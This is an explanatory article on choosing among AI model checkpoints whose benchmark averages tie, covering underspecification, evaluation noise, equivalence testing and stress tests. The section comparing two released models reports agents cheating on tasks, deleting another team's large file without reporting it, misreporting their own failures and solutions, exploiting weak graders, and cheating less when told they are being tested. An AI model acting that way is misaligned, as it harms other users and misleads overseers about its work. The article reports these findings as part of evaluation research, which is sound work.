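# Choosing between near-equivalent model checkpoints when average benchmark scores tie

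## How a developer ends up with several models that score the same

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. Developers save checkpoints throughout training and usually end up with several they could release. To choose one, they commonly run them all on a set of benchmarks (standard tests with fixed scoring) and compare the average scores. The top few averages can be so close that the ranking gives no reason to prefer one checkpoint to another.

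The developer still has to release something, and the versions may differ in ways that the average does not show. One may be worse at a task that some users depend on, or may cheat more often when it works unsupervised. Statisticians and decision theorists have long studied this kind of choice under uncertainty, and the rules they have proposed can lead to different choices from the same test results.

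### Where the candidates come from

A candidate is any version of the model that the developer could release. Developers build language models in two phases, and how candidates arise depends on this process.

In pretraining, the developer trains a network with random initial weights to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further, typically on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring process rates the model's answers and training makes highly rated ones more likely. Post-training shapes much of what users notice, including when the model refuses a request and how it behaves as an agent, using software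 tools over many steps.

The simplest source of candidates is a single training run. Developers save checkpoints at intervals, partly so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. The last checkpoint is not always the best, because further training may raise a coding score while lowering a score for factual accuracy. Many developers therefore stop training when performance on data kept out of training stops improving, or go back to the checkpoint from that point. This practice, called early stopping, is a form of checkpoint selection by average score.

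Developers also get candidates by repeating a training run and changing only the seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices. Each seed gives a different model, and there is no substantive reason to prefer one seed to another. In pretraining, the seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Post-training starts from existing weights, so the seed mostly affects the order of the examples and which answers the model produces during reinforcement learning.

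Other candidates differ by design. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. A team might train one fine-tune on more medical conversations and another on more programming, or keep the data fixed and change the reward settings, for example by penalising long answers more heavily. Because pretraining a large model is so expensive, developers rarely repeat it just to try another seed, so most candidates for a release probably share a base model.

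How closely they are related affects what a developer can infer from one about another.

| Two candidates | What they share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring checkpoints of one post-training run | The base model and nearly all later training | A short stretch of training |
| Two post-training runs with different seeds | The base model, the data and the settings | Random choices in post-training |
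| Two fine-tunes with different data or rewards | The base model | What the developer trained the model to do |
| Two pretraining runs with different seeds | The data and the settings | The starting weights and every random choice since |

Candidates near the top of the table will probably make many of the same mistakes. But the table is only a rough guide, because a short stretch of reinforcement learning with a badly designed reward can change behaviour more than a new seed does. Research findings about one kind of candidate also may not apply to another. For example, an experiment that compares models pretrained from different starting weights does not establish how much two checkpoints saved an hour apart will differ.

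### Headline scores and ties

Developers usually rank candidates by a headline score, which is the average over a set of benchmarks. Two candidates tie when the difference between their headline scores is too small to matter or too small to distinguish from noise. For example, a developer might decide that nobody would notice a gap of 0.2 points, however accurately it was measured. A gap of two points could matter a good deal if it were real, but it might only reflect which questions the benchmarks happened to contain.

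Ties result partly from the way developers work. The candidates come from similar recipes, all tuned to raise the same benchmarks. Scores also tend to flatten late in a run, when each training step changes the weights less. The developer then discards every candidate with a clearly lower score, so the remaining candidates have similar scores.

Two models can have the same average score but different scores on individual benchmarks. Suppose one model scores six points higher than another on a coding benchmark, six points lower on a benchmark of medical questions, and the same on everything else. If the benchmarks are weighted equally, the two averages are identical. Anyone who looks at the separate results can find this kind of difference. Differences in behaviour that none of the benchmarks measure are harder to find, and the theory of underspecification is mainly about those.

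### Underspecification

A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that score equally on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, set out the idea for models that learn to map inputs to correct outputs, such as images to diagnoses. Training data come from some distribution P. The procedure returns a predictor *f*, chosen from the class F of all functions that the model could represent. The developer judges *f* by its risk, the average penalty for its errors on data from P:

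R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(X), Y)]

Here X is an input, Y is the correct output, and ℓ is the penalty for answering *f*(X) when the correct output is Y. The developer estimates the risk on a held-out test set of examples drawn at random from the same source as the training data but not used in training.

Many predictors in F may have a risk close to the lowest achievable. D'Amour and colleagues call this set of near-optimal predictors F*. If the procedure selects predictors only by held-out risk, it returns an arbitrary member of F*. The set may well contain a predictor that would behave properly in use, but the procedure has no way to identify it.

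D'Amour and colleagues liken this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions. Suppose a model predicts *y* from two measurements by the formula *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and *x*₁, *x*₂ and *y* are equal in every training example. Any two weights that add up to 1 then predict perfectly. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all have zero error, and a larger test set from the same source would leave them tied. But on a new case where *x*₁ is 1, *x*₂ is 0 and *y* equals *x*₁, the first model correctly predicts 1, while the second predicts 0 and the third 0.5. The two measurements never differed in the training or test data, so neither training nor testing could show which one the model should rely on.

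Some arbitrary choices in training are deliberate rather than random. Besides the seed, D'Amour and colleagues point to how a developer initialises the weights and the schedule for shrinking the training steps, which people often choose because they make training run smoothly. Such choices can leave the held-out score unchanged and still alter what the model does in use. In experiments on medical images, language and other data, the same team found that models trained identically except for the seed performed differently on stress tests, which each check one required behaviour that the average score does not measure.

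D'Amour and colleagues distinguish failures in use caused by underspecification from structural failures, in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. One of their examples of structural failure is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink does help predict the label in such data, so a predictor with the best possible held-out score has to use it. All the top candidates would share the defect, and fixing it would require different data. Choosing carefully among candidates helps only under underspecification, when they disagree with one another and some may be free of the defect without scoring lower on average.

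The theory does not fit language models exactly, because the benchmarks behind a headline score are not random draws from the training data, and many set tasks quite unlike predicting text. The central step still holds, because a developer who selects on one score has no basis for choosing among candidates that tie on it, wherever the score comes from. The tied candidates need not differ by much. F*, the set of tied models, could in principle contain a thousand models that behave almost identically, and experiments are needed to find out how varied it is in practice.

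### Two released models that tie on an index

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a headline score for models from different companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level at the top of the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two models and four others for Epoch AI on tasks from the group's own work, and none of the six met the group's standard for its employees.

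*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports on an earlier round in which the previous versions of the two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both averaged 65%. Their output met 65% of the rubric items that the group would use to judge a person's work, and a person who submitted such work would have to revise it. The items also differ in difficulty. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models under test. Two models could therefore meet the same share of items even if one makes many small mistakes and the other makes a few that ruin the work.

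GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were also close on the index, at 166 and 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A company that wanted a programming assistant would have learned more from the software engineering scores than from the overall ranking, which put GPT-6 Astra first.

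The two newer models scored close together on the index but got different results in a safety test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results from the security startup Gray Swan, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Cheating in this test covers more than fooling a scorer. In one case Faisal describes, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

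That fivefold ratio is uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. If the interval for Claude Fable 5.2 is similar, its lower end is not far above GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%. The rate may also depend on whether the model sees signs that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for Claude Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used a single tempting environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

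Tied safety scores can mislead in the same way as tied capability scores. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both score 4.1% in Gray Swan's test, but on a separate benchmark that peralice helped to build, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in roughly 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in roughly 30%. The real difference may be smaller than that gap, because when peralice read the transcripts more closely, they found Claude Fable 5.2 misdescribing its own solutions and came to think that it exploits weak graders about as much as Claude Opus 5.5 does.

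So a buyer who plans to leave agents unattended on shared machines has some reason to prefer GPT-6.2 Astra, which the buyer could not have learned from the near-equal index scores. But different companies trained the two models separately from the start, so comparing them shows what an average can hide without measuring how much the checkpoints of one model vary. Checkpoints that share a base model could differ far less.

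### The decision and its three rules

A developer with tied candidates can choose between them in steps. The first is to check that the scores really tie, since a real and sizeable difference might be enough to decide the choice. The second is to consider what differences the tied scores could miss, given how the candidates are related and what the benchmarks leave out. The developer then lists the scenarios that matter (kinds or conditions of use) and estimates each candidate's loss in each one, meaning the harm or cost it would cause, on the same scale throughout. Next, the developer applies a selection rule to these losses to choose a model. Finally, the developer retests that model before releasing it, because part of its lead in one round of measurements may be due to luck.

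Three selection rules are the main contenders:

- Under the expected-loss rule, the developer weights each scenario by its probability and chooses the candidate with the lowest average loss.
- Under the worst-case rule, the developer finds each candidate's highest loss in any scenario and chooses the candidate for which that figure is lowest.
- Under the minimax-regret rule, the developer measures how much worse each candidate is, scenario by scenario, than the best candidate available there, and chooses the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

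Only the expected-loss rule requires the developer to put probabilities on the scenarios.

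## Testing whether the scores really tie

Suppose candidate A scores 71.0% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions and candidate B scores 70.0%. To judge whether the scores tie, the developer has to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce.

### Three sources of noise

Question noise arises because a benchmark contains only some of the questions its designers could equally well have written, and a different selection would have given each model a slightly different score. Answer noise arises because a language model usually picks each next word at random from the likely ones, so it may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Training noise comes from the random choices made during training. A model trained with a different seed, or a checkpoint saved slightly earlier, would have scored a little differently.

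Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates question noise from answer noise with a standard identity, the law of total variance:

total variance = variance across questions of the model's average score on each + average variance across repeated answers to the same question

The developer measures each kind of noise by repeating a different part of the process.

| What the developer repeats | What this measures | What it misses |
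|---|---|---|
| The same model on the same questions | Answer noise | Question noise and training noise |
| The same model on fresh questions of the same kind | Question noise, plus answer noise if the model answers each question once | Training noise |
| New seeds or neighbouring checkpoints on the same questions | Training noise, plus some answer noise | Question noise |

Fresh questions are expensive, so in practice developers estimate question noise from how much the scores vary across the questions they have.

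Rerunning a benchmark can give false confidence in a small lead. Wang imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, each giving the same answers on every run. One gets 50 right and the other gets 52. Every rerun would repeat the two-question lead, but each model's total would typically shift by about five on a new set of 100 questions. Similarly, one training run may score above another at every checkpoint only because every checkpoint was tested on the same questions.

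Training noise matters most to a developer comparing training recipes, who needs to train each recipe with several seeds. A developer choosing between two saved checkpoints will release one of them unchanged, so an advantage counts even if it came from a lucky seed. The noise that matters for this choice comes from which questions the benchmark includes and how each checkpoint happens to answer them on a given run.

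### The standard error of a difference

The standard error of a score is roughly how far it typically is from the score the model would get over all questions of that kind. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of right answers and *n* is the number of questions. For A, which scored 71% on 1,000 questions, it is 1.4 points. If B had answered a separate set of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.4² + 1.4²), or about 2.0 points. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Two equally good models would differ by that much about one time in twenty by chance. A would therefore need to lead B by about four points for the difference to be significant.

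But A and B answered the same questions, and similar models tend to find the same questions hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends comparing models question by question. Suppose the answers break down like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 650 | 60 |
| **A wrong** | 50 | 240 |

Only the 110 questions on which the models disagree affect the difference. Give each question +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.010, which is A's one-point lead, and its standard error is

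√((0.110 − 0.010²)/1,000) = 0.0105, or 1.05 points.

The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from −1.1 to 3.1 points. It includes zero, so the scores tie in the sense that the lead is too small to distinguish from noise. Comparing the checkpoints question by question nearly halved the standard error without any further testing.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler et al., 2026) uses an exact version of this comparison, McNemar's test, to check whether a change has made a model worse. If A and B were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. A fair coin tossed 110 times lands heads 60 times or more about one time in five, so a split of 60 to 50 in A's favour is weak evidence that A is better.

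The 110 disagreements may still reflect real differences between the models, but some are probably noise. Kübler and colleagues found that answers often flip even when the model hasn't changed. The developer can check by running A twice. If the two runs differ on 100 questions, the comparison with B is little evidence of a real difference. If they differ on only 20, A and B probably differ in which questions they can answer, even though their totals are almost the same.

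These formulas assume that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. Some reading benchmarks ask many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. On one such benchmark, DROP, Miller found that allowing for this dependence tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

A headline score averaged over ten benchmarks may draw on thousands of questions and measure the average on those ten precisely, but it provides only ten observations of how the candidates would compare on an eleventh. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) found a similar problem within a single benchmark. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, they ranked 15 models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The models were clearly distinguishable when every answer counted as a separate observation. But when each subject counted as one observation, to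 estimate how the models might rank on new subjects, the ranks overlapped and three models could each have been fourth.

### Reducing question and answer noise

More questions reduce both kinds of noise. Under assumptions Miller considers reasonable, a benchmark needs about 1,000 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points. Sampling several answers to each question reduces only the answer noise. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, Miller calculates that two answers per question cut the variance of a model's score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number could cut it by more than two-thirds.

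Extra answers can help more when the developer compares models on the same questions, because this removes much of the question noise. Wang measured both kinds of noise over many pairs of models and found that answer noise was typically larger. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for a significant result if the developer ignores the pairing, or by 8 points if the developer uses it. Also averaging many answers lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

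Miller advises against removing answer noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions. The model may then always correctly answer a question it would otherwise get right 60% of the time, and always fail one it would otherwise get right 40% of the time.

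### How much neighbouring checkpoints vary

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured training noise in 465 language models on 30 benchmarks. The models had between 60 million and 32 billion weights. For each benchmark, they defined two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, over models trained with similar amounts of computation

noise = standard deviation of one run's last few checkpoint scores / their mean

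On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the scores of the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion weights spanned 1.7 points. The team also trained 20 models of that size, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across these models also varied more across the final checkpoints (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). A developer can therefore roughly estimate seed noise, the variation caused by these random choices, from saved checkpoints without training more models.

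Heineman and colleagues then tested whether a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio shows how useful it is for making decisions. They used the ranking of existing small models, trained on 25 datasets, to predict how larger models trained on the same datasets would rank. The ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often the predictions were right.

Three changes made the predictions better:

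- Averaging the scores of several final checkpoints raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 68.9% to 71.3%, on the average of all 30 benchmarks.
- Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratios raised the share on MMLU by 2.6 points, even though there were fewer questions.
- Replacing right-or-wrong scoring with a measure of how probable the model found the correct answer raised the share from 77.0% to 83.7%, again on the 30-benchmark average.

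These gains came from choosing datasets with small models, and they carry over only partly to choosing a release. An average over five checkpoints describes a stretch of training, but the developer can release only one of the five unless it averages their weights into a new candidate. In Wang's data on 500 software tasks, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised one training run's lead over another from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. That is good evidence about the runs but weaker evidence about any one checkpoint. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) averages the weights of recent checkpoints instead of their scores, but it uses the merged model only for testing, so the merged model's score has the same limitation. Dropping noisy subjects could also remove an area in which the candidates differ. For tied candidates, more questions and more answers per question are safer ways to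 reduce noise.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show equivalence

A test can fail to find a difference because the models are equally good or because the test is too small. If the developer had used only 100 questions, with only A right on six and only B right on five, A's lead would still be one point, but the 95% interval would run from −5.5 to 7.5 points. The difference would not be statistically significant, yet A could still be five points better.

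To show equivalence, the developer first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then runs two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out checkpoint A being better than checkpoint B by the margin or more, and the other tests whether they rule out A being worse by that much. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the developer can conclude that the checkpoints are equivalent within the margin. The same check can be done by seeing whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus and plus the margin.

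On 1,000 questions, the 90% interval for the difference between A and B runs from −0.7 to 2.7 points. The equivalence test fails with a margin of two points because the interval extends past that margin. The scores are too close to separate, but the developer cannot conclude that the gap is below two points. The test would have passed with a margin of three points, which is why the developer must choose the margin before seeing the results.

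Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of questions such a test needs:

*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √*d* / *m*)²

Here *d* is the share of questions on which the models disagree and *m* is the margin. For A and B, with 11% disagreement and a margin of two points, the formula gives about 1,700 questions. Halving the margin would quadruple that number. If the true difference is zero, a sample of this size gives an 80% chance of passing each one-sided test but only a 60% chance of passing both. Singh describes the formula as giving 80% power, but that is correct only for each test separately. An 80% chance of passing both would take about 2,350 questions.

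Singh applied the equivalence test to public results for compressed models, which store their weights less precisely to make them cheaper to run. Each comparison tested a compressed model against its original on one task. Of 1,398 comparisons involving older models, 4.9% passed with a margin of two points, while 26.5% showed a significant difference. Most of the rest had too little data to show either equivalence or a difference. Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found no margin stated in advance for any of them.

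A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports that four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, by at most 4.8 points, but still passed an equivalence test with a margin of ten points. A margin that wide would be useless for release candidates a point or two apart.

Even when two models pass an equivalence test, the result applies only to their average scores. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model and its original had exactly the same score, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

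### Keeping a set of candidates

If the data can't identify a winner, the developer can keep every candidate that might be the best and choose among them on other grounds. Hansen, Lunde and Nason developed a way to do this for economic forecasting in *The Model Confidence Set* (2011). Their procedure first tests whether all the candidates are equally good. If the test rejects this, the procedure removes a candidate that performed poorly and tests the rest again. It stops when the test no longer finds a difference. With tests at the 5% level and enough data, the remaining set contains the best candidate at least 95% of the time.

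The size of the set depends on how informative the data are. When Hansen and colleagues compared inflation forecasts, a period of volatile inflation left only a few models in the set, while a calm period gave them little information about which models were best. Staying in the set therefore doesn't prove that models are equivalent, and a small enough benchmark might not eliminate any models. Developers can also require a minimum difference before eliminating a model. Neuhof and Benjamini test whether one model beats another by more than a margin, such as two points, so a model stays in the set unless the data show that it is worse by enough to matter.

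*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, could not distinguish its top model on question answering from 15 others, and suggests choosing among the 16 on criteria such as transparency or sustainability. It counted models as indistinguishable if their confidence intervals overlapped, but a question-by-question comparison would probably have separated some of them.

Developers often check the rankings while an evaluation is still running and stop when the result looks clear. This makes ordinary tests invalid, because each check adds another chance of a false positive. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked their rankings 200 times. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

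Their alternative treats evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets, question by question, that A will outscore B. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The developer can therefore check the results after every question and stop at any time. With more than two models, the method combines the results of many such gamblers. *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) extends the model confidence set in a similar way. A developer who prefers ordinary tests can fix the number of questions beforehand and check the results once.

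### Rankings made by an AI judge

Many tasks have no single right answer, so developers often use another language model as a judge. Xu, Li and Salas studied this approach in *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking* (2026), using fine-tuned checkpoints that answer questions about images. They repeatedly drew subsets of 500 to 800 from about 2,400 samples and checked whether the ranking of the checkpoints stayed the same.

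At first, 32.5% of the pairwise orderings reversed between subsets. Many of the images contained text too blurred or obscured for people to read, so neither a person nor a judge could tell whether an answer was right. After the team removed these images, the reversal rate fell to 11.2%, but the test also became narrower. On unreadable images, some models expressed uncertainty while others gave detailed and possibly invented answers, and a developer may well want to know which a candidate does.

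The judging method also mattered. In pointwise ranking, the judge scores each answer separately. In listwise ranking, it is given the answers of several checkpoints, typically four to six, and puts them in order. In pairwise ranking, which Xu and colleagues used only for the finalists, it compares two answers at a time. The consistency of the top choice across subsets was 0.38 for pointwise, 0.82 for listwise and 0.89 for pairwise ranking. Some of the gain from listwise to pairwise may have come from having fewer candidates to tell apart.

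A ranking can be consistent across subsets and still be wrong. Language-model judges are known to favour longer answers, answers shown in a certain position and answers they wrote themselves. If one checkpoint writes longer answers than the others, a judge that favours longer answers could rank it first in every subset. Drawing more subsets would not reveal the mistake, because the same judge scores them all.

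Xu and colleagues sent a few low-confidence cases to human reviewers. They report that their full procedure agreed best with human judgment, but they give no figures. Reviewing only low-confidence cases would mostly miss a stable bias, because a stable bias produces high confidence. To catch one, a developer would also need people to review a random sample of the judge's consistent verdicts.

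## Evidence that equal scores hide different behaviour outside the test set

Two models with the same score often get different questions right. For a release, how differently they behave on inputs unlike those in the benchmarks matters more. Researchers study this by training the same model many times, checking that the resulting models score alike on the usual test, and then giving them a different kind of test.

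### A hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Developers usually adapt it to a task by attaching a small classifier and fine-tuning the whole network. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, did this 100 times for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The runs used the same pretrained BERT, data and settings, and differed only in the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

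All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out sentence pairs from the same source as the training data. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of these sentence pairs.

McCoy and colleagues then ran the models on HANS, which tests whether a model relies on shortcuts to judge if one sentence implies another. One shortcut is to guess that the second sentence follows whenever it uses only words from the first. That guess is often right in ordinary data, but HANS includes pairs for which it is wrong. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On these subject-object swaps, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, while random guessing would score 50%. On sentences with an added prepositional phrase, it ranged from 4% to 76%.

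The models' results were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS. Even within the most variable category, all 100 models failed on passive sentences, scoring between 0% and 4%. A developer choosing among the 100 could have reduced errors on swaps but not on passives.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found the models that handled word order better in a separate region of the loss landscape from those that handled it worse. Gradually changing the weights of a model in one region into those of a model in the other produces intermediate models that perform worse than either. The better models were therefore not just slightly further along in training.

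### Changing only the seed

D'Amour and colleagues applied a similar protocol to photographs, medical images, language and hospital records. They trained a model several times, changing only something that should not matter, usually the seed. After confirming that the models scored almost equally on held-out data, they ran stress tests of three kinds:

- A stratified test divides the ordinary test set into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compares a model's accuracy across them.
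- A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as images from an unfamiliar camera.
- A contrastive test changes one detail of an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't, or fails to change when it should.

They then asked how much the stress-test results varied, whether held-out scores predicted them, and whether the differences were too systematic to be noise. The table gives some of their results, with standard deviations across models in brackets.

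| Models | Held-out result | Stress test | Stress-test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers | 75.9% correct (0.1) | Pixelated images | 19.7% correct (2.4) |
| 30 larger BiT image classifiers | 86.2% correct (0.1) | Images with altered contrast | 46.2% correct (1.9) |
| 100 BERT models rating how similar two sentences are | Correlation with human ratings of 0.87 to 0.90 | Reliance on gender stereotypes about jobs | Correlation of 0.3 to 0.7 |
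| 100 BERT models working out what a pronoun refers to | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Reliance on gender stereotypes about jobs | Correlation of 0.26 to 0.51 |

If the ResNet-50 scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 models would be about half a point apart on ordinary images and 11 points apart on pixelated ones.

For the language tests, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. They then varied the gender in sentences about occupations. The correlation in the last column measures how closely the resulting change in a model's output followed the real share of women in each job, and so how much the model relied on gender stereotypes. Held-out accuracy predicted this reliance poorly, with rank correlations of 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns, so a model could be accurate without relying heavily on stereotypes.

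The team also repeated the HANS experiment with these five copies of BERT. The rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on HANS was 0.07, compared with about 0.4 for a test with spelling errors. Results on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, so a model that did well on one might do badly on another.

The medical evidence is more mixed. Ten networks for detecting eye disease differed more from one another on images from a camera not used in training than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of those images did not easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). Two of the networks gave similarly reliable risk estimates for the four cameras used in training but not for the new one. In a second experiment, on skin conditions, the networks varied more than noise would readily explain on only one of four skin types (*p* = 0.03). Four independent tests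 would produce at least one result that extreme by chance about one time in nine. D'Amour and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

They also examined 15 models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. They shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models' performance fell and varied more between models. Two models that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions for mostly different patients and at mostly different times.

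Small score differences between seeds can still be mostly noise from the choice of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunes of the smaller version of BERT on one task. Their test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of their true accuracy on that kind of data was only 0.21. For the larger version of BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation reflected real differences in accuracy. Noise from the choice of questions could not produce a range as wide as the 0% to 66% on HANS.

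### Shared faults and faults that vary

D'Amour and colleagues treat variation between identically trained models as a sign of underspecification, because a structural failure, such as relying on surgical ink, should appear in all of them. Even where models differ, choosing the best one can gain little. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the 50 ResNet-50 models all did badly, averaging 25.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

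If models trained identically except for the random seed behave differently, training did not determine that behaviour. But if they all behave the same way, the data may still not have required it. The training method may favour one easy pattern every time, even when other patterns would predict the training labels equally well. In that case, a better model with the same score may exist, but the developer won't find it by trying more seeds.

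### Searching for models that ordinary training misses

In statistics, a Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is below some threshold. Predictive multiplicity means that such models make conflicting predictions about individual cases. For example, pairs of the ResNet-50 models above disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images on average, although each model got about 76% right. Both terms usually describe behaviour on data like the training data, whereas underspecification also covers behaviour on other data.

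Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, developed a way to find varied members of such a set. They train several models together and penalise them for relying on the same features. For each training example *x*, they calculate each model's input gradient, ∇*f*(*x*), which describes how its output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For each pair of models, the penalty is

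cos²(∇*f*₁(*x*), ∇*f*₂(*x*))

The penalty is largest when two models are sensitive to the same changes and zero when their gradients are at right angles. On its own, it tends to produce models that each depend on a few isolated pixels, so a second penalty keeps the gradients close to the ways natural images vary. The team then removes both penalties and trains each model further on the parts of the input it relies on most.

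They tried the method on images made of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In the training data, every tile predicted the label perfectly. Ordinary training produced a model that used only the handwritten digit. It scored 99.8% when that tile determined the answer but 50%, no better than guessing, when the house number or the vehicle did. Of eight models trained with the new method, the best for each tile scored 99.7% on handwritten digits, 90.9% on house numbers, 81.4% on clothing and 67.4% on vehicles. These scores were close to those of models trained directly on each task.

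Teney and colleagues also used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals that models classify as tumour or normal. Ordinary training gave 68.4% accuracy on images from hospitals outside the training data. The best models found by the full method averaged 82.5%, but the team picked them by their results on these new hospitals, so the figure is what an ideal choice would achieve. Accuracy on the original hospitals did not show which models would do well on the new ones. Even between two sets of new hospitals, the best models were usually different.

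They conclude that performance on data like the training data cannot be used to select a model for other data without added assumptions. But a small labelled sample from the intended use may be enough. When they set aside 1% of the new images, fewer than 1,000, accuracy on that sample correlated at 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest. The models in this experiment differed widely, however, and a sample that small would often fail to separate candidates two or three points apart.

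### Whether accuracy elsewhere follows the test score

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, present the main evidence against the conclusion that equal scores hide different behaviour outside the test set. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on data like its training data (in distribution) and on different data (out of distribution). After they rescaled both accuracies, the points often lay close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models when the new data were a new version of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. On several datasets, changing the settings, the amount of data or the length of training moved models along the line but not away from it.

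Where this pattern holds, the model with the best held-out score should also do best on the new data, and tied models should remain roughly tied. Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on a new one. When one kind of random noise was added to small photographs, the share of variation in accuracy explained by the linear trend fell to 44%. Miller and colleagues see no clear contradiction with the results of D'Amour and colleagues, because accuracy follows the trend under some changes in the data but not others.

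A close fit across thousands of models is also weak evidence about which of two tied candidates is better. The fit looks closer when the models cover a wider range of accuracy. If out-of-distribution accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points across all models, and a typical model is one point away from the line, the line explains 1 − 1²/15², or about 99.6%, of the variation. Two models with identical held-out scores would still typically differ by a point or so on the new data, and the line would not predict which was better. A difference that small matters little, so the objection is partly right. The choice matters more when a change in the data breaks the pattern, and the held-out scores alone don't show when that will happen.

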